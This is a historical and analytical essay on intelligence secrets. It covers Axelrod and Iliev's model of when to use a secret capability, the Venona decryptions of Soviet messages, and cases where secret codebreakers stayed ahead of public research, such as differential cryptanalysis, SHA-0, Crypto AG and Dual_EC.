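Let V be the value of owning the secret. With probability p the owner uses it, gains G, and has a chance S of still owning it next year. Otherwise the owner gains nothing this year and has a chance P of still owning it. So

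V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV

and solving for V gives

V = pG / (1 − wpS − w(1 − p)P)

Suppose the roll of a fair die sets the stakes each year, with w = 0.9 and S = 0.3. That value of S is realistic for software, because Axelrod and Iliev cite an average life of 312 days for attacks that use a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and if such attacks end at a steady rate, about 31% of them last a year. With a threshold of 3 and P = 0.8, p is 4/6 and G is 4.5, so V = 3 / (1 − 0.18 − 0.24) = 5.17. The results for the other thresholds are below.

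| Use the secret when the roll is | p | G | V if P = 0.8 | V if P = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 6/6 | 3.5 | 4.79 | 4.79 |
| 2 or more | 5/6 | 4.0 | 5.09 | 5.31 |
| 3 or more | 4/6 | 4.5 | **5.17** | 5.70 |
| 4 or more | 3/6 | 5.0 | 4.95 | **5.90** |
| 5 or more | 2/6 | 5.5 | 4.26 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 2.82 | 4.55 |

The best threshold rises from 3 to 4 when P rises from 0.8 to 0.98. By using the secret, the owner loses w(P − S)V in future value. With P = 0.8, that loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 5.17, or about 2.3, so a stake of 3 justifies using the secret. With P = 0.98, the loss is about 3.6, so a stake of 3 is too small. Owners should use a secret sooner if it is likely to expire soon, because holding back preserves less of its value.

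Greater stealth also lowers the threshold, but it makes the secret more valuable. If P stays at 0.8 and S rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the best policy is to use the secret at every opportunity, and V nearly doubles to 9.46. Under the Allied rules, reconnaissance flights and other cover stories raised S, and the ban on risking Ultra for a passing tactical advantage set a threshold.

Persistence was low for naval Enigma. The Germans shut the British out by adding a fourth rotor in February 1942, and Naumov (2019) notes in *Intelligence in Strategic Games* that they unknowingly did so again with a new codebook in March 1943. Two interruptions in the 21 months after June 1941 suggest only about a one-in-three chance of reading the traffic for a full year without interruption. This estimate is crude, and Bletchley recovered both times, but it supports the British decision to use the decrypts constantly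 in the Atlantic, since saving them for a greater emergency would have preserved very little.

Stakes in international affairs vary more than the rolls of a die, so Axelrod and Iliev suggest doubling them with each face, to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With P = 0.8 and S = 0.3, the owner should then wait for a 16 or a 32, which come up in one year out of three. By waiting, the owner runs a 29% risk that the secret expires before its first use.

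### Stuxnet and rare earths

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. They judged its persistence to be low because it relied on four unknown software flaws. Its stealth was good, since it escaped detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high because delaying Iran's program was worth most before Iran could build a bomb. All three factors favored prompt use, and the worm was used promptly.

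The first part of this argument is weak. By the figures Axelrod and Iliev cite for web browsers, a given flaw has about a 98% chance of going a year without independent researchers rediscovering it. Four such flaws would have about a 92% chance of all lasting the year. High stakes alone explain the timing about as well.

Axelrod and Iliev give a trade embargo as their example of a secret used too early. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China stopped exporting rare earths, the metals that go into electronics and cars. China controlled 97% of world exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had used a durable, highly visible form of leverage on a minor dispute and could not use it again in the same way.

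China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, and foreign manufacturers still depended on them. China had kept its leverage after revealing it because its customers were slow to replace a cheap supplier. A victim may know about a weakness without having fixed it, so S depends on how fast the victim can respond as well as whether the victim notices.

### When showing a capability is worth more than hiding it

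In the model, an owner gains only by using the secret, but governments can also gain by letting a rival know what they can do. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) examines when a state in a long peacetime rivalry should reveal a capability that depends on secrecy. A hidden capability cannot deter anyone. The rival may not believe an announcement without proof, but proof may help it find a countermeasure.

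Their answer depends on whether the owner could replace the capability and how well the rival is likely to respond. Green and Long's earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), gives an example of each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme in the early 1980s, CANOPY WING, to disrupt Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the Americans kept quiet. In 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed its intercepts of their voice radio to show that Moscow was lying. Green and Long suggest that it could take this risk because it had other sources and the Soviet air defence force was likely to resist an expensive overhaul of its communications.

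Most codebreaking, like CANOPY WING, is better kept hidden. A broken high-grade cipher is hard to replace as a source, and the victim can usually change it. By both tests, Britain should not have publicly read out decrypted Soviet telegrams in 1927. The case for hiding a break is weaker when the victim would need years to replace the cipher, but that delay also makes the break more valuable to an owner who stays silent.

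Green and Long also describe a middle course: a government can show what a capability does but hide how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. In a review of Green and Long's work, *Article Review 145*, James Holmes (2020) goes further and says that governments need not choose between concealing and revealing.

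Codebreaking is harder to use as a threat than other secret capabilities, because a government can only demonstrate it by revealing what it has learned. If the government quotes a rival's message, the rival can look up which cipher carried it, but if the government disguises the source, the rival looks for a spy and has no reason to fear codebreakers.

In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Benjamin Jensen identifies three reasons to reveal a secret capability in a crisis: to avoid direct military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. A broken cipher is poorly suited to all three, because revealing the break would give the enemy reason to change the cipher just before the fighting in which reading it would be most useful.

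### Where codebreaking differs from the models

Axelrod and Iliev count both espionage and sabotage as "use", but reading an intercepted message leaves no trace on the sender's side. A codebreaker can do it every day for years, and the risk comes from acting on the contents. Some actions carry almost no risk. In 1944 the Allies could plan the Normandy landing around their picture of the German divisions without the Germans seeing anything unusual, whereas each supply ship the Allies sank gave the enemy a clue. The secret's owner should therefore weigh how visible an action is as well as how much is at stake. Forgery is always visible because the victim receives the false message.

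Reading traffic also keeps codebreakers in practice. Holmes objects that a weapon kept completely secret may fail in action because nobody has practised with it. Codebreakers can practise on live traffic, but if they stop, they fall behind on codebooks, callsigns and likely cribs. A break left idle may therefore have a lower P than one in daily use, a possibility the model does not allow for.

It also keeps S the same however often the owner has acted, although rivals accumulate evidence. *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) uses Enigma as its example in a repeated game about how often to act before a rival becomes suspicious. In the German case, each suspicious loss added to the evidence, but each inquiry that cleared Enigma gave the next investigators a reason to trust it, an effect the British could not have counted on.

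The model also draws each year's stakes independently, whereas high stakes tend to come in clusters, as in a war. Axelrod's earlier article touches on this in a note. If a secret has a fixed chance of expiring each year, it is more likely to expire before the next important event in peacetime than in wartime, because important events are further apart. A government that expects a long peace therefore has a reason to use the secret now, for example to influence its rival's defence spending.

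Organisations may not follow the best threshold even if they know it. An officer who exposes a source causes a visible disaster, while nobody may ever notice the opportunities a cautious officer misses. This encourages officers to hoard secrets, and the tight restrictions on Magic before Pearl Harbor are consistent with this. Strict secrecy also keeps planners from preparing to use what they have. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players lack access to secret programmes. To these players, the programmes seem like what one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Green and Long recommend a single committee with its own full-time staff to decide what to hide and what to show. Some organisations don't hoard, however. Axelrod and Iliev note that Chinese military hackers kept spying on American companies when the stakes were fairly low, even though their targets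 often caught them.

The most common practical objection is that the owner does not know S, P or the odds of future stakes. Axelrod and Iliev offer only rough benchmarks for S and P, and say the greatest need is to estimate the gains. A codebreaker has some help in estimating S, since the victim may discuss its suspicions in the cipher the codebreaker is reading, as Japan did with Purple in 1941.

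In the dice example, setting the threshold one step too high or too low loses less than 5% of the secret's value. Larger errors can lose much more, depending on their direction. With P = 0.8, an owner who always waits for a six loses 46% of the value, while one who uses the secret at every chance loses only 7%. With the doubling stakes and P = 0.98, using it at every chance loses 42%, while waiting for the top stake loses only 2%. So the advice depends heavily on how much more the rarest events matter than ordinary ones, which no government can measure reliably.

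The model also has only one owner. Axelrod and Iliev leave the case of two rivals, each with secrets to use against the other, to future work, but they do consider the effect of more people searching for flaws. Someone is then more likely to find any given flaw and tell the victim. This lowers both P and the best threshold, so owners should use their secrets sooner. A government that has just acquired a better way of finding weaknesses in ciphers should therefore ask how soon its rivals will have one too.

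## What did Venona show about old messages and betrayal?

Venona was the American and British effort to read Soviet messages from the 1940s. Soviet spies reported on it within a few years, but the codebreakers kept solving messages until 1980. They could do this because Moscow had already sent the messages and could not take them back. Venona therefore does not fit Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which a secret stops working once the victim finds out.

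### Pads printed twice

Soviet missions abroad encrypted their telegrams much as the Japanese navy did with JN-25, by turning words into code numbers and adding other digits to them without carrying. The Soviet clerks took those digits from a one-time pad, a booklet of random numbers that only the sender and receiver held.

If nobody reuses a page of key, a codebreaker who intercepts 0275 learns nothing, because each of the 10,000 possible four-digit code groups has a key that would turn it into 0275. But in 1942 the Soviet plant that made the pads produced about 35,000 pages of duplicate key, according to NSA's *VENONA An Overview*. Hatch (2022) suggests in *Venona* that the likely cause was wartime pressure as the German army approached Moscow. The Soviets distributed the duplicates so that their own users would not notice.

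Suppose two clerks in different offices use the same key, 9041.

| | First message | Second message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code group | 1234 | 5678 | 4444 |
| Key from the pad | 9041 | 9041 | 0000 |
| Group sent | 0275 | 4619 | 4444 |

The codebreaker sees only the bottom row. Subtracting 0275 from 4619 without borrowing cancels the key and gives 4444, which is also the difference between the two original code groups. Two unknown groups could form 100 million pairs, but only 10,000 of them differ by 4444, so a correct guess at one group reveals the other. If the first group is probably 1234, then the key was probably 9041 and the second group 5678.

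Soviet trade telegrams gave the Americans some very good cribs, or guesses at the text behind the code. Clerks sent long telegrams in parts and began each later part with the number of the part before it. That number was visible on the outside of the earlier part, so the Americans could guess four code groups with near certainty.

The Venona codebreakers had much less to work with than they had against JN-25, where they could line up many messages that used the same additives. They never found a Soviet page used more than twice, and most cryptanalysts of the time thought two uses were too few to break the messages.

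### From numbers to words

On 1 February 1943 Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher a few weeks earlier, began sorting Soviet telegrams at Arlington Hall, the US Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia. The Army had been collecting them since 1939 without studying them. Benson (1995), a once top-secret history written with the help of the codebreaker Cecil Phillips, describes what followed.

In October 1943 Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in civilian life, used punched-card machines to compare the beginnings and endings of 10,000 trade messages, which can form about 50 million pairs. The machines found seven long matches, and Hallock's colleagues discovered that many neighbouring messages matched too.

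The trade telegrams mostly listed supplies that the United States was openly sending to its Soviet ally. They mattered because the Soviet security service, later called the KGB, had received copies of some of the key pages used to encrypt them. An analyst who worked out the key to a shipping list could use it to decrypt a spy's report encrypted with the same page.

The analysts had to find out which messages shared a page of key. On 1 May 1944 the KGB accidentally made this easier. Its clerks had been indicating the page with a disguised two-digit number, but now they began sending the page's first five-digit group unencrypted. In November Genevieve Feinstein, who as Genevieve Grotjan had found the repeated sequences in Purple, suspected that these groups came straight from the key pages. Her colleagues checked them against an index of probable key from the trade messages. Two random five-digit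 groups match only once in 100,000 comparisons, so real matches stood out. Within days the team had found several hundred reused pages.

Removing the key left only code numbers. Arlington Hall had never seen the KGB's codebook, so Meredith Gardner, a linguist, had to work out what each number meant from repetition and context. He extracted his first phrase on 31 July 1946. On 20 December he broke into a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists working on the atomic bomb. By April 1949 the team had recovered 4,144 meanings, about half of all it would ever recover.

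This was the easier of the KGB's two codebooks because its numbers followed alphabetical order, so every solved word narrowed the choices for its neighbours. The KGB had used a less orderly book until late 1943. Samuel Chew broke into that book in 1953, and analysts then realised that they already had a photocopy of a partly burned copy. Finnish forces had seized the burned copy from a Soviet consulate in 1941, and an American team had found the photocopy in a German castle in 1945.

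Gardner began working regularly with Robert Lamphere of the FBI in October 1948, and British codebreakers joined the effort around the same time. By 1952 the codebreakers had at least partly solved almost all the New York and Washington KGB messages from 1944 and 1945 that they would ever solve. The programme continued until 1 October 1980 because the FBI, the CIA and the British still hoped to identify more agents. The director of the CIA released the first translations in July 1995 (Benson and Warner, *Venona*, 1996).

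### How much they could read

NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) puts the total at about 3,000 translated messages. The share that the codebreakers could read varied enormously.

| Messages | Share read |
|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1942 | 1.8% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1943 | 15% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval intelligence, Washington and Moscow, 1943 | About 50% |

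How many New York messages the codebreakers could read from a given year depended mainly on how many duplicated pages the clerks happened to use. They translated 23 of the nearly 1,300 messages the New York station sent in 1942. The only naval intelligence messages they read were from 1943.

Many of the translations have gaps. Analysts marked a passage "unrecovered" if they might have solved it with more text, and "unrecoverable" if it was enciphered with a pad page that had no duplicate. Later work could not fill the second kind of gap, because the cipher was unbreakable where the Soviets had used their pads properly.

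### Late news about spies

The messages named, mostly by covername, several hundred people in the United States whom Soviet intelligence described as agents or contacts. The most damaging reports concerned the atomic bomb. An agent called REST, and later CHARLES, appeared in messages from 1944 that Arlington Hall solved mostly in 1948 and 1949. According to notes from the time, quoted by Benson, investigators identified him as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, on 25 August 1949, four days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

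Fuchs confessed in January 1950. His confession helped the FBI find his courier, Harry Gold, and Gold led the FBI to David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos. Greenglass named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. In 1947, Gardner had reported on an agent called ANTENNA and later LIBERAL, and in June 1950 Lamphere told him that the agent was probably Rosenberg.

The British diplomat Donald Maclean took even longer to identify. In 1947 Gardner found references to "Material G" in KGB messages from Washington but could not tell whether "G" was a person or a category of documents. The material turned out to be British Foreign Office telegrams. In August 1950 Carolyn Gray, another analyst, recovered a passage saying that "G." had been given a telegram from Churchill to Roosevelt to decipher, which suggested that "G" was a person with access to such traffic. Analysts could not read the covername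 HOMER in a related message until the spring of 1951. Maclean fled to the Soviet Union that May.

Venona could therefore help catch spies who were still active, but it came too late to stop their wartime spying. One exception to this delay was the link between Moscow and Canberra, the Australian capital, on which the codebreakers read some messages soon after the Soviets sent them.

### What a covername proves

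To accuse someone based on a decrypt, an investigator must have the right translation, match the covername to the right person, and show that the KGB officer's description of that person was true. Analysts made mistakes in the matching. At the end of 1949 Arlington Hall still listed Joel Barr, an engineer, as a possible ANTENNA. One translation identified the covername BUMBLEBEE as Greenglass until someone corrected it by hand to Walter Lippmann, the newspaper columnist.

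The case of William Weisband, a Soviet agent inside Arlington Hall, shows how a tentative identification can later be stated as fact. In June 1943 the New York station reported that an agent called ZVENO had spent four weeks learning Italian at a school in "...INGTON, VIRGINIA" and expected to reach Britain at the end of July. Weisband had spent the previous month on a course at Arlington Hall, probably in Italian, and he arrived in Britain on 29 July. The password for ZVENO's next contact began "Hullo, Bill". Benson's 1995 history says Weisband was only "possibly" ZVENO, because another agency might have run an Italian course nearby. The later NSA booklet, also by Benson, omits that qualification.

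According to the same history, a name in the traffic is not certain proof of secret work for the Soviets. Victor Navasky, a former editor of *The Nation*, went further and described much of the supposed espionage as "exchanges of information among people of good will", mostly innocent and legal, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Walter and Miriam Schneir, who wrote about the Rosenberg case, objected that historians trusted the incomplete translations and the covername identifications too much.

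Navasky's description may fit people whom a KGB officer mentioned once after a conversation, but not ROBERT, whom the FBI identified as Gregory Silvermaster, a government economist. The New York station told Moscow in one message that it had 56 rolls of film from him. The Schneirs' objection is harder to dismiss, because most of the unidentified covernames in the New York traffic appear three times or fewer, so there is little evidence to check an identification against.

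The case of Alger Hiss, a senior State Department official, remains disputed. Lamphere wrote in 1950 that the agent ALES might be Hiss, and Benson considers the identification certain. Kai Bird and Svetlana Chervonnaya have argued that another official, Wilder Foote, fits the message better.

The decrypts also support different conclusions about Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953. The messages show Julius running a group of agents. In November 1944 the New York station told Moscow that Ethel knew about her husband's work but did not "work" herself because of her health. Whether "work" meant a job or espionage, the message is good evidence that she knew but only weak evidence that she took part.

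### The price of keeping it out of court

No jury saw a Venona decrypt. The FBI used the messages to choose whom to investigate and then had to find evidence it could present openly. It succeeded with the Rosenbergs because Greenglass and others testified, but it often failed when nobody confessed. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, appeared in one message under his real name, yet the government never charged him.

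Decrypts first led the FBI to Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee. Agents arrested her in March 1949 with secret papers in her handbag, and juries convicted her twice. She never served a prison sentence, because appeal courts objected to the FBI's wiretaps and to her arrest without a warrant. The prosecutors could not tell the court about the decrypts that had made the FBI suspicious.

In 1956 Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, considered whether to use the messages at trial. He doubted that a court would admit them, since no witness to the original exchange could testify, and he expected defence lawyers to demand access to the unsolved messages. Keeping the messages secret therefore probably prevented fewer convictions than the quality of the evidence might suggest.

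Secrecy also kept information from people investigating leaks. Gardner recalled being ordered to withhold his results from the US Navy, the CIA, the British and even colleagues who were helping him. The CIA was not officially briefed until 1953. When the FBI asked NSA about a wartime leak, NSA suggested looking for a naval officer who had supposedly carried Soviet decrypts to the White House, a lead that Benson calls preposterous.

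By then Moscow had known about the work for years. Secrecy still helped to hide which messages the Americans had solved, and therefore which agents were in danger. But it also left the American public arguing about the Rosenbergs for more than forty years without the best evidence.

### Weisband and Philby

The first warning probably reached the KGB in the spring of 1944. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet agents, later told the FBI that Lauchlin Currie, an aide to Roosevelt, had said the United States was about to break the Soviet code. Currie denied it. The warning was premature, because Arlington Hall could not yet read any KGB messages. That May the KGB changed its page indicator, which helped the codebreakers. The warning may have prompted the change, but Benson found no proof that it did.

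Weisband did more harm. He was born in Egypt, spoke fluent Russian and had handled a Soviet source in California's aircraft industry before the US Army drafted him in 1942. He came to Arlington Hall in late 1944 and probably joined its Russian section in early 1945. As one of the section's best linguists, he helped anyone who was struggling with a translation. Colleagues remembered him wandering from desk to desk, and Gardner said that Weisband had looked over his shoulder as he decoded the list of atomic scientists.

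Venona eventually exposed Weisband. The FBI identified a KGB source called NEEDLE in the messages as Jones York, an aircraft engineer. In April 1950 York told the FBI that Weisband had once been his handler. Weisband admitted nothing. He served a year in prison for contempt after disobeying a grand jury, but the government never tried him for espionage. Oliver Kirby, who had run the Russian section, told Benson that the codebreaking agency was content to avoid the publicity of a trial.

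Kim Philby saw more of the codebreakers' results, though he had less access to their desks. He arrived in Washington in October 1949 as the British Secret Intelligence Service's representative and received summaries and translations as part of his job until June 1951. He was too late to protect Fuchs, but he could follow the search for HOMER, and he had Maclean warned in time to escape. Guy Burgess, another Soviet agent in the British foreign service, fled with Maclean.

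### The traffic that went dark

While Gardner was working on old KGB messages, other American and British codebreakers were reading current Soviet military, police and civil traffic. During 1948 they lost access to one important system after another. The Soviets changed ciphers and moved many encrypted messages from radio to landlines, which Western listening stations could not intercept. In November the head of British codebreaking wrote to his American counterpart about the sudden disappearance of high-grade traffic.

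Some people at NSA later called the loss "Black Friday" and dated it to 20 December 1949. That day was a Tuesday, and Benson says nothing important happened to Venona then. The loss of current traffic had come more than a year earlier. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, with Soviet approval, the United States could no longer read the systems that might have carried signs of the preparations, though nobody can say whether those signs would have been enough for a warning.

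Weisband is the most likely cause, but the evidence against him is circumstantial. A US Navy study in October 1948 found no clear evidence of a leak and thought the changes could be ordinary security improvements. Frank Rowlett, who had led the daily work on Purple, recalled that an official inquiry had concluded the Soviets discovered the weaknesses themselves, though he and others suspected a spy. Benson and Phillips concluded that Weisband had all the access he needed to betray the systems, but conceded that they could not firmly attribute any single change to him.

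Most of the important identifications from the KGB's stored messages came after Weisband saw Gardner's first results in 1946. Fuchs, Rosenberg and Maclean all appeared in messages that the Soviets had sent by 1945, and giving every clerk a perfect new pad in 1947 would not have changed those messages. Even if exposure ends a codebreaker's access to future messages, it cannot protect the ones already collected. This is also why someone might store encrypted internet traffic today.

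Moscow could still limit the use of the old messages by warning the agents mentioned in them, as it did with Maclean. The codebreakers could solve only messages that somebody had kept. The US Army had saved Soviet telegrams that it could not read, and had photographed the copies held by American cable companies. The British had a roomful of unsorted Soviet traffic during the war and destroyed it. John Tiltman, who gave the order, said they regretted it afterwards.

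A few messages between Moscow and its London station survived because British radio operators recorded them in September 1945. That month Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, defected in Canada. Moscow told the London station that the information from an agent called STANLEY about "the events in Canada" was correct. STANLEY was Philby, who was in Washington when the codebreakers discovered that these messages used duplicated pads. Benson thinks Philby probably knew about the discovery. The codebreakers apparently first recovered the name STANLEY in September 1951, three months after Philby left Washington.

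## How far ahead of public research have secret codebreakers been?

The Soviet Union learned about Venona from spies. It was unlikely to learn about such methods from published research, because in the 1940s almost nobody outside governments and a few companies studied codebreaking. University researchers took up the subject in the 1970s. Since then, a government with a secret break has also risked an outsider finding the same weakness and publishing it.

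For a few discoveries since 1945, it is possible to date both the secret find and the public one.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Found in public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | GCHQ, January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| The method now called RSA | GCHQ, November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Diffie–Hellman key agreement | GCHQ, written up August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months on paper |
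| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974, and the NSA | 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years |
| A flaw in the SHA-0 hash function | The NSA, by April 1994 | 1997 and 1998 | 3 to 4 years |
| The collision method in the Flame malware | Flame's makers, by about February 2010 | June 2012 | About 2 years, but a similar method was already public |

### Public-key methods at GCHQ

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the successor to Bletchley Park. Like everyone else, he assumed that two people needed a shared secret before they could communicate securely. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and subtract it at their own end. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, yet the caller would need no key. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls working out in bed one night that written messages could be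 protected in a similar way.

James Ellis's 1970 paper proved that public-key encryption was possible in principle but gave no practical method. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, which was RSA with one number fixed instead of freely chosen. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the 1973 system, but Ellis credits Cocks and cites his paper. Their colleague Malcolm Williamson devised the key-agreement method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman later published. He wrote it up three months before they published, but long after thinking of it, so his real lead was longer.

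GCHQ's lead was in making ciphers, and it did not help Britain read anyone's messages. The public inventors also soon went further. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that GCHQ never thought of digital signatures. He adds that it did not see the method as a way to solve the problem of distributing keys, but Ellis says his work began with that problem. GCHQ kept its earlier discovery secret until 1997, twenty years after its lead had disappeared.

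### Sixteen years of differential cryptanalysis

The longest lead in the table is for a method of attack. In the early 1970s an IBM team designed the cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The team knew of a method that could break many similar ciphers and designed DES to resist it.

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker has the victim's machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Comparing the messages in a pair cancels out the key at the point where the cipher adds it, much as subtracting one Soviet telegram from another did in Venona. The cipher then passes the bits through substitution tables, which turn some differences into others more often than chance would. In one DES table, for example, one particular input difference produces one particular output difference in 8 of 32 pairs, compared with 2 if the differences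 were spread evenly. An attacker who follows the most likely differences through the whole cipher can work back to the key.

Coppersmith, who had been on the DES design team, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules secret because publishing them would have given away the technique and weakened the American advantage over other countries.

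The first public signs of differential cryptanalysis came in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of its ideas against a Japanese cipher called FEAL. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990), Biham and Shamir set out the general method and used it to break DES reduced from 16 rounds to 8 in a few minutes on a PC. Their later attack on full DES was useless in practice because it needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

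The United States therefore had a general method of attack for about fifteen years while other countries designed ciphers without knowing about it. Nobody has published evidence of which ciphers, if any, the NSA broke with it.

The secrecy also led critics to suspect that the NSA had hidden a trap door in the DES tables, which were unusually strong. The cipher's real weakness was its publicly known key length of 56 bits, a compromise between IBM and the NSA. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying one key after another.

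Public research may have overtaken the IBM team by 1993. That year Mitsuru Matsui, of Japan's Mitsubishi Electric, published linear cryptanalysis, which looks for linear equations that relate message, ciphertext and key bits and hold slightly more often than chance. The improved version needs about 9 trillion messages to break DES, but the attacker does not have to choose them. The design rules that Coppersmith published guard against only the simplest form of this attack. The designers apparently did not know the full method, though someone else may have known it and chosen not to tell them.

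### One extra line in SHA-0

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature normally signs the fingerprint. If an attacker finds a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other.

NIST issued a hash function designed by the NSA, now called SHA-0, in May 1993. In April 1994 NIST announced that "government mathematicians" had discovered a minor flaw in it. The correction rotated some of the data by one bit. *Thoughts on the NSA's correction to SHA* (1994) implemented this change with one more line of machine-level code. The corrected version, SHA-1, became the standard in 1995. Neither NIST nor the NSA explained what was wrong with the original.

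SHA-0 produces 160-bit fingerprints, so finding a collision by brute force should take about 2^80 attempts. In 1998, Chabaud and Joux reduced this to 2^61, about 500,000 times less work, in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. They made small changes to a message whose effects cancelled out a few steps later. Their method gave no advantage against SHA-1, which is good evidence that the NSA had fixed the same flaw or a closely related one.

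According to *Efficient Collision Search Attacks on SHA-0*, by Wang, Yu and Yin, another outsider, Xiaoyun Wang, had already derived the same pattern of changes by algebra in 1997, before Chabaud and Joux found it independently by computer search. Joux produced an actual collision only in August 2004, using 80,000 hours of processor time.

The NSA's lead here was modest in other ways too. The agency had missed the flaw in its own design for at least a year, and in 2005, only ten years after the correction, Wang and her colleagues published an attack on SHA-1 itself.

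### Flame

In May 2012 security companies announced the discovery of Flame, spyware that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread partly by posing as a Microsoft update, using a forged certificate. The forgers had exploited MD5, an old hash function. They took two certificates, a harmless one that Microsoft's system would sign and one that they wanted to use, and calculated extra data that gave both the same MD5 fingerprint. The signature on the first certificate was then also valid for the second.

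Marc Stevens, of the Dutch research institute CWI, had helped invent this kind of attack and at first assumed that Flame used his version, public since June 2009. His forensic software showed that Flame used a variant nobody had published. Goodin (2012), in *Flame's crypto attack may have needed $200,000 worth of compute power*, reported an estimate that the attack would cost $200,000 on computers rented from Amazon.

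Flame's makers were clearly capable of original cryptanalysis, but they could have got almost all of its benefit from published work. The forged certificate dated from February 2010, when Stevens's own method had been public for months. They could forge it only because part of Microsoft's system still relied on MD5.

Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at the University of Pennsylvania, said at the time that he could think of no other case, outside espionage or war, of an attack in the field that used unpublished cryptanalysis. According to Network Computing, he also expected agencies to be very reluctant to risk exposing a new technique by using it in malware. Flame exposed its makers' technique by delivering the forged certificate to its victims, which allowed Stevens to study it.

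### Rigging lasted longer

The longest known advantage of the period came from selling bad encryption machines. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption equipment to more than 120 countries, for $5.75 million. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Greg Miller, *Washington Post*, 2020) is based on the CIA's internal history.

Crypto AG sold secure machines to a few friendly governments and weakened ones to the rest. NSA specialists altered the algorithms so that the output looked random but the agency could solve it quickly, sometimes in seconds instead of months. In the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from the company's machines. Germany left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA sold the company's assets in 2018.

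The arrangement continued despite repeated warnings. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, but according to the CIA, it resumed buying the equipment almost immediately. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG, so the United States gained no direct advantage over its two main rivals.

Dual_EC, a random number generator, was an attempt to rig a public standard. Computers need random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. Dual_EC starts from a secret number and, at each step, uses two published points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, to produce two results.

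- *Output.* It multiplies Q by a secret number r and publishes most of the result.
- *Next state.* It multiplies P by the same r and uses the result to produce the next number.

If whoever chose the points P and Q made P equal to e times Q, they can multiply the output, rQ, by e to get rP, the next state. About 32 bytes of output are enough to predict all later output. Anyone else would have to find e, which is as hard as breaking elliptic-curve cryptography.

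NIST included the Dual_EC random number generator in a standard in 2006. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, described the possible back door in August 2007, but they could not prove that anybody knew e, the secret number needed to use it. NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014. By then Reuters had reported that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products.

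A back door like this is safe only while its owner controls Q. The network equipment maker Juniper used Dual_EC in its firewalls with its own choice of Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that Q with another, which would have let them decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper did not notice until 2015.

These two cases do not measure a lead in research, because outsiders can work out a mathematical idea for themselves but not a secret number or a hidden shareholder. This probably explains why the Crypto AG arrangement lasted 48 years, three times as long as the longest lead in the table.

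### What the Snowden documents showed

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. They contain a good deal about rigging. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (Bernstein and Lange, 2016) cites reports of an NSA programme that spent $250 million a year to "insert vulnerabilities" into systems and influence standards. Other documents describe stolen keys, hacked devices and help from companies.

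The documents leaked by Edward Snowden contain little about mathematics. The intelligence budget request for 2013 mentioned investment in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities", and a British briefing from 2010 reported that huge amounts of encrypted internet data had become readable. Neither explained how, and staff had instructions not to ask. But documents that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2014 show the NSA struggling with well-designed encrypted email and chat programs, and one describes the agency as having only "a handful" of in-house techniques against ciphers such as AES.

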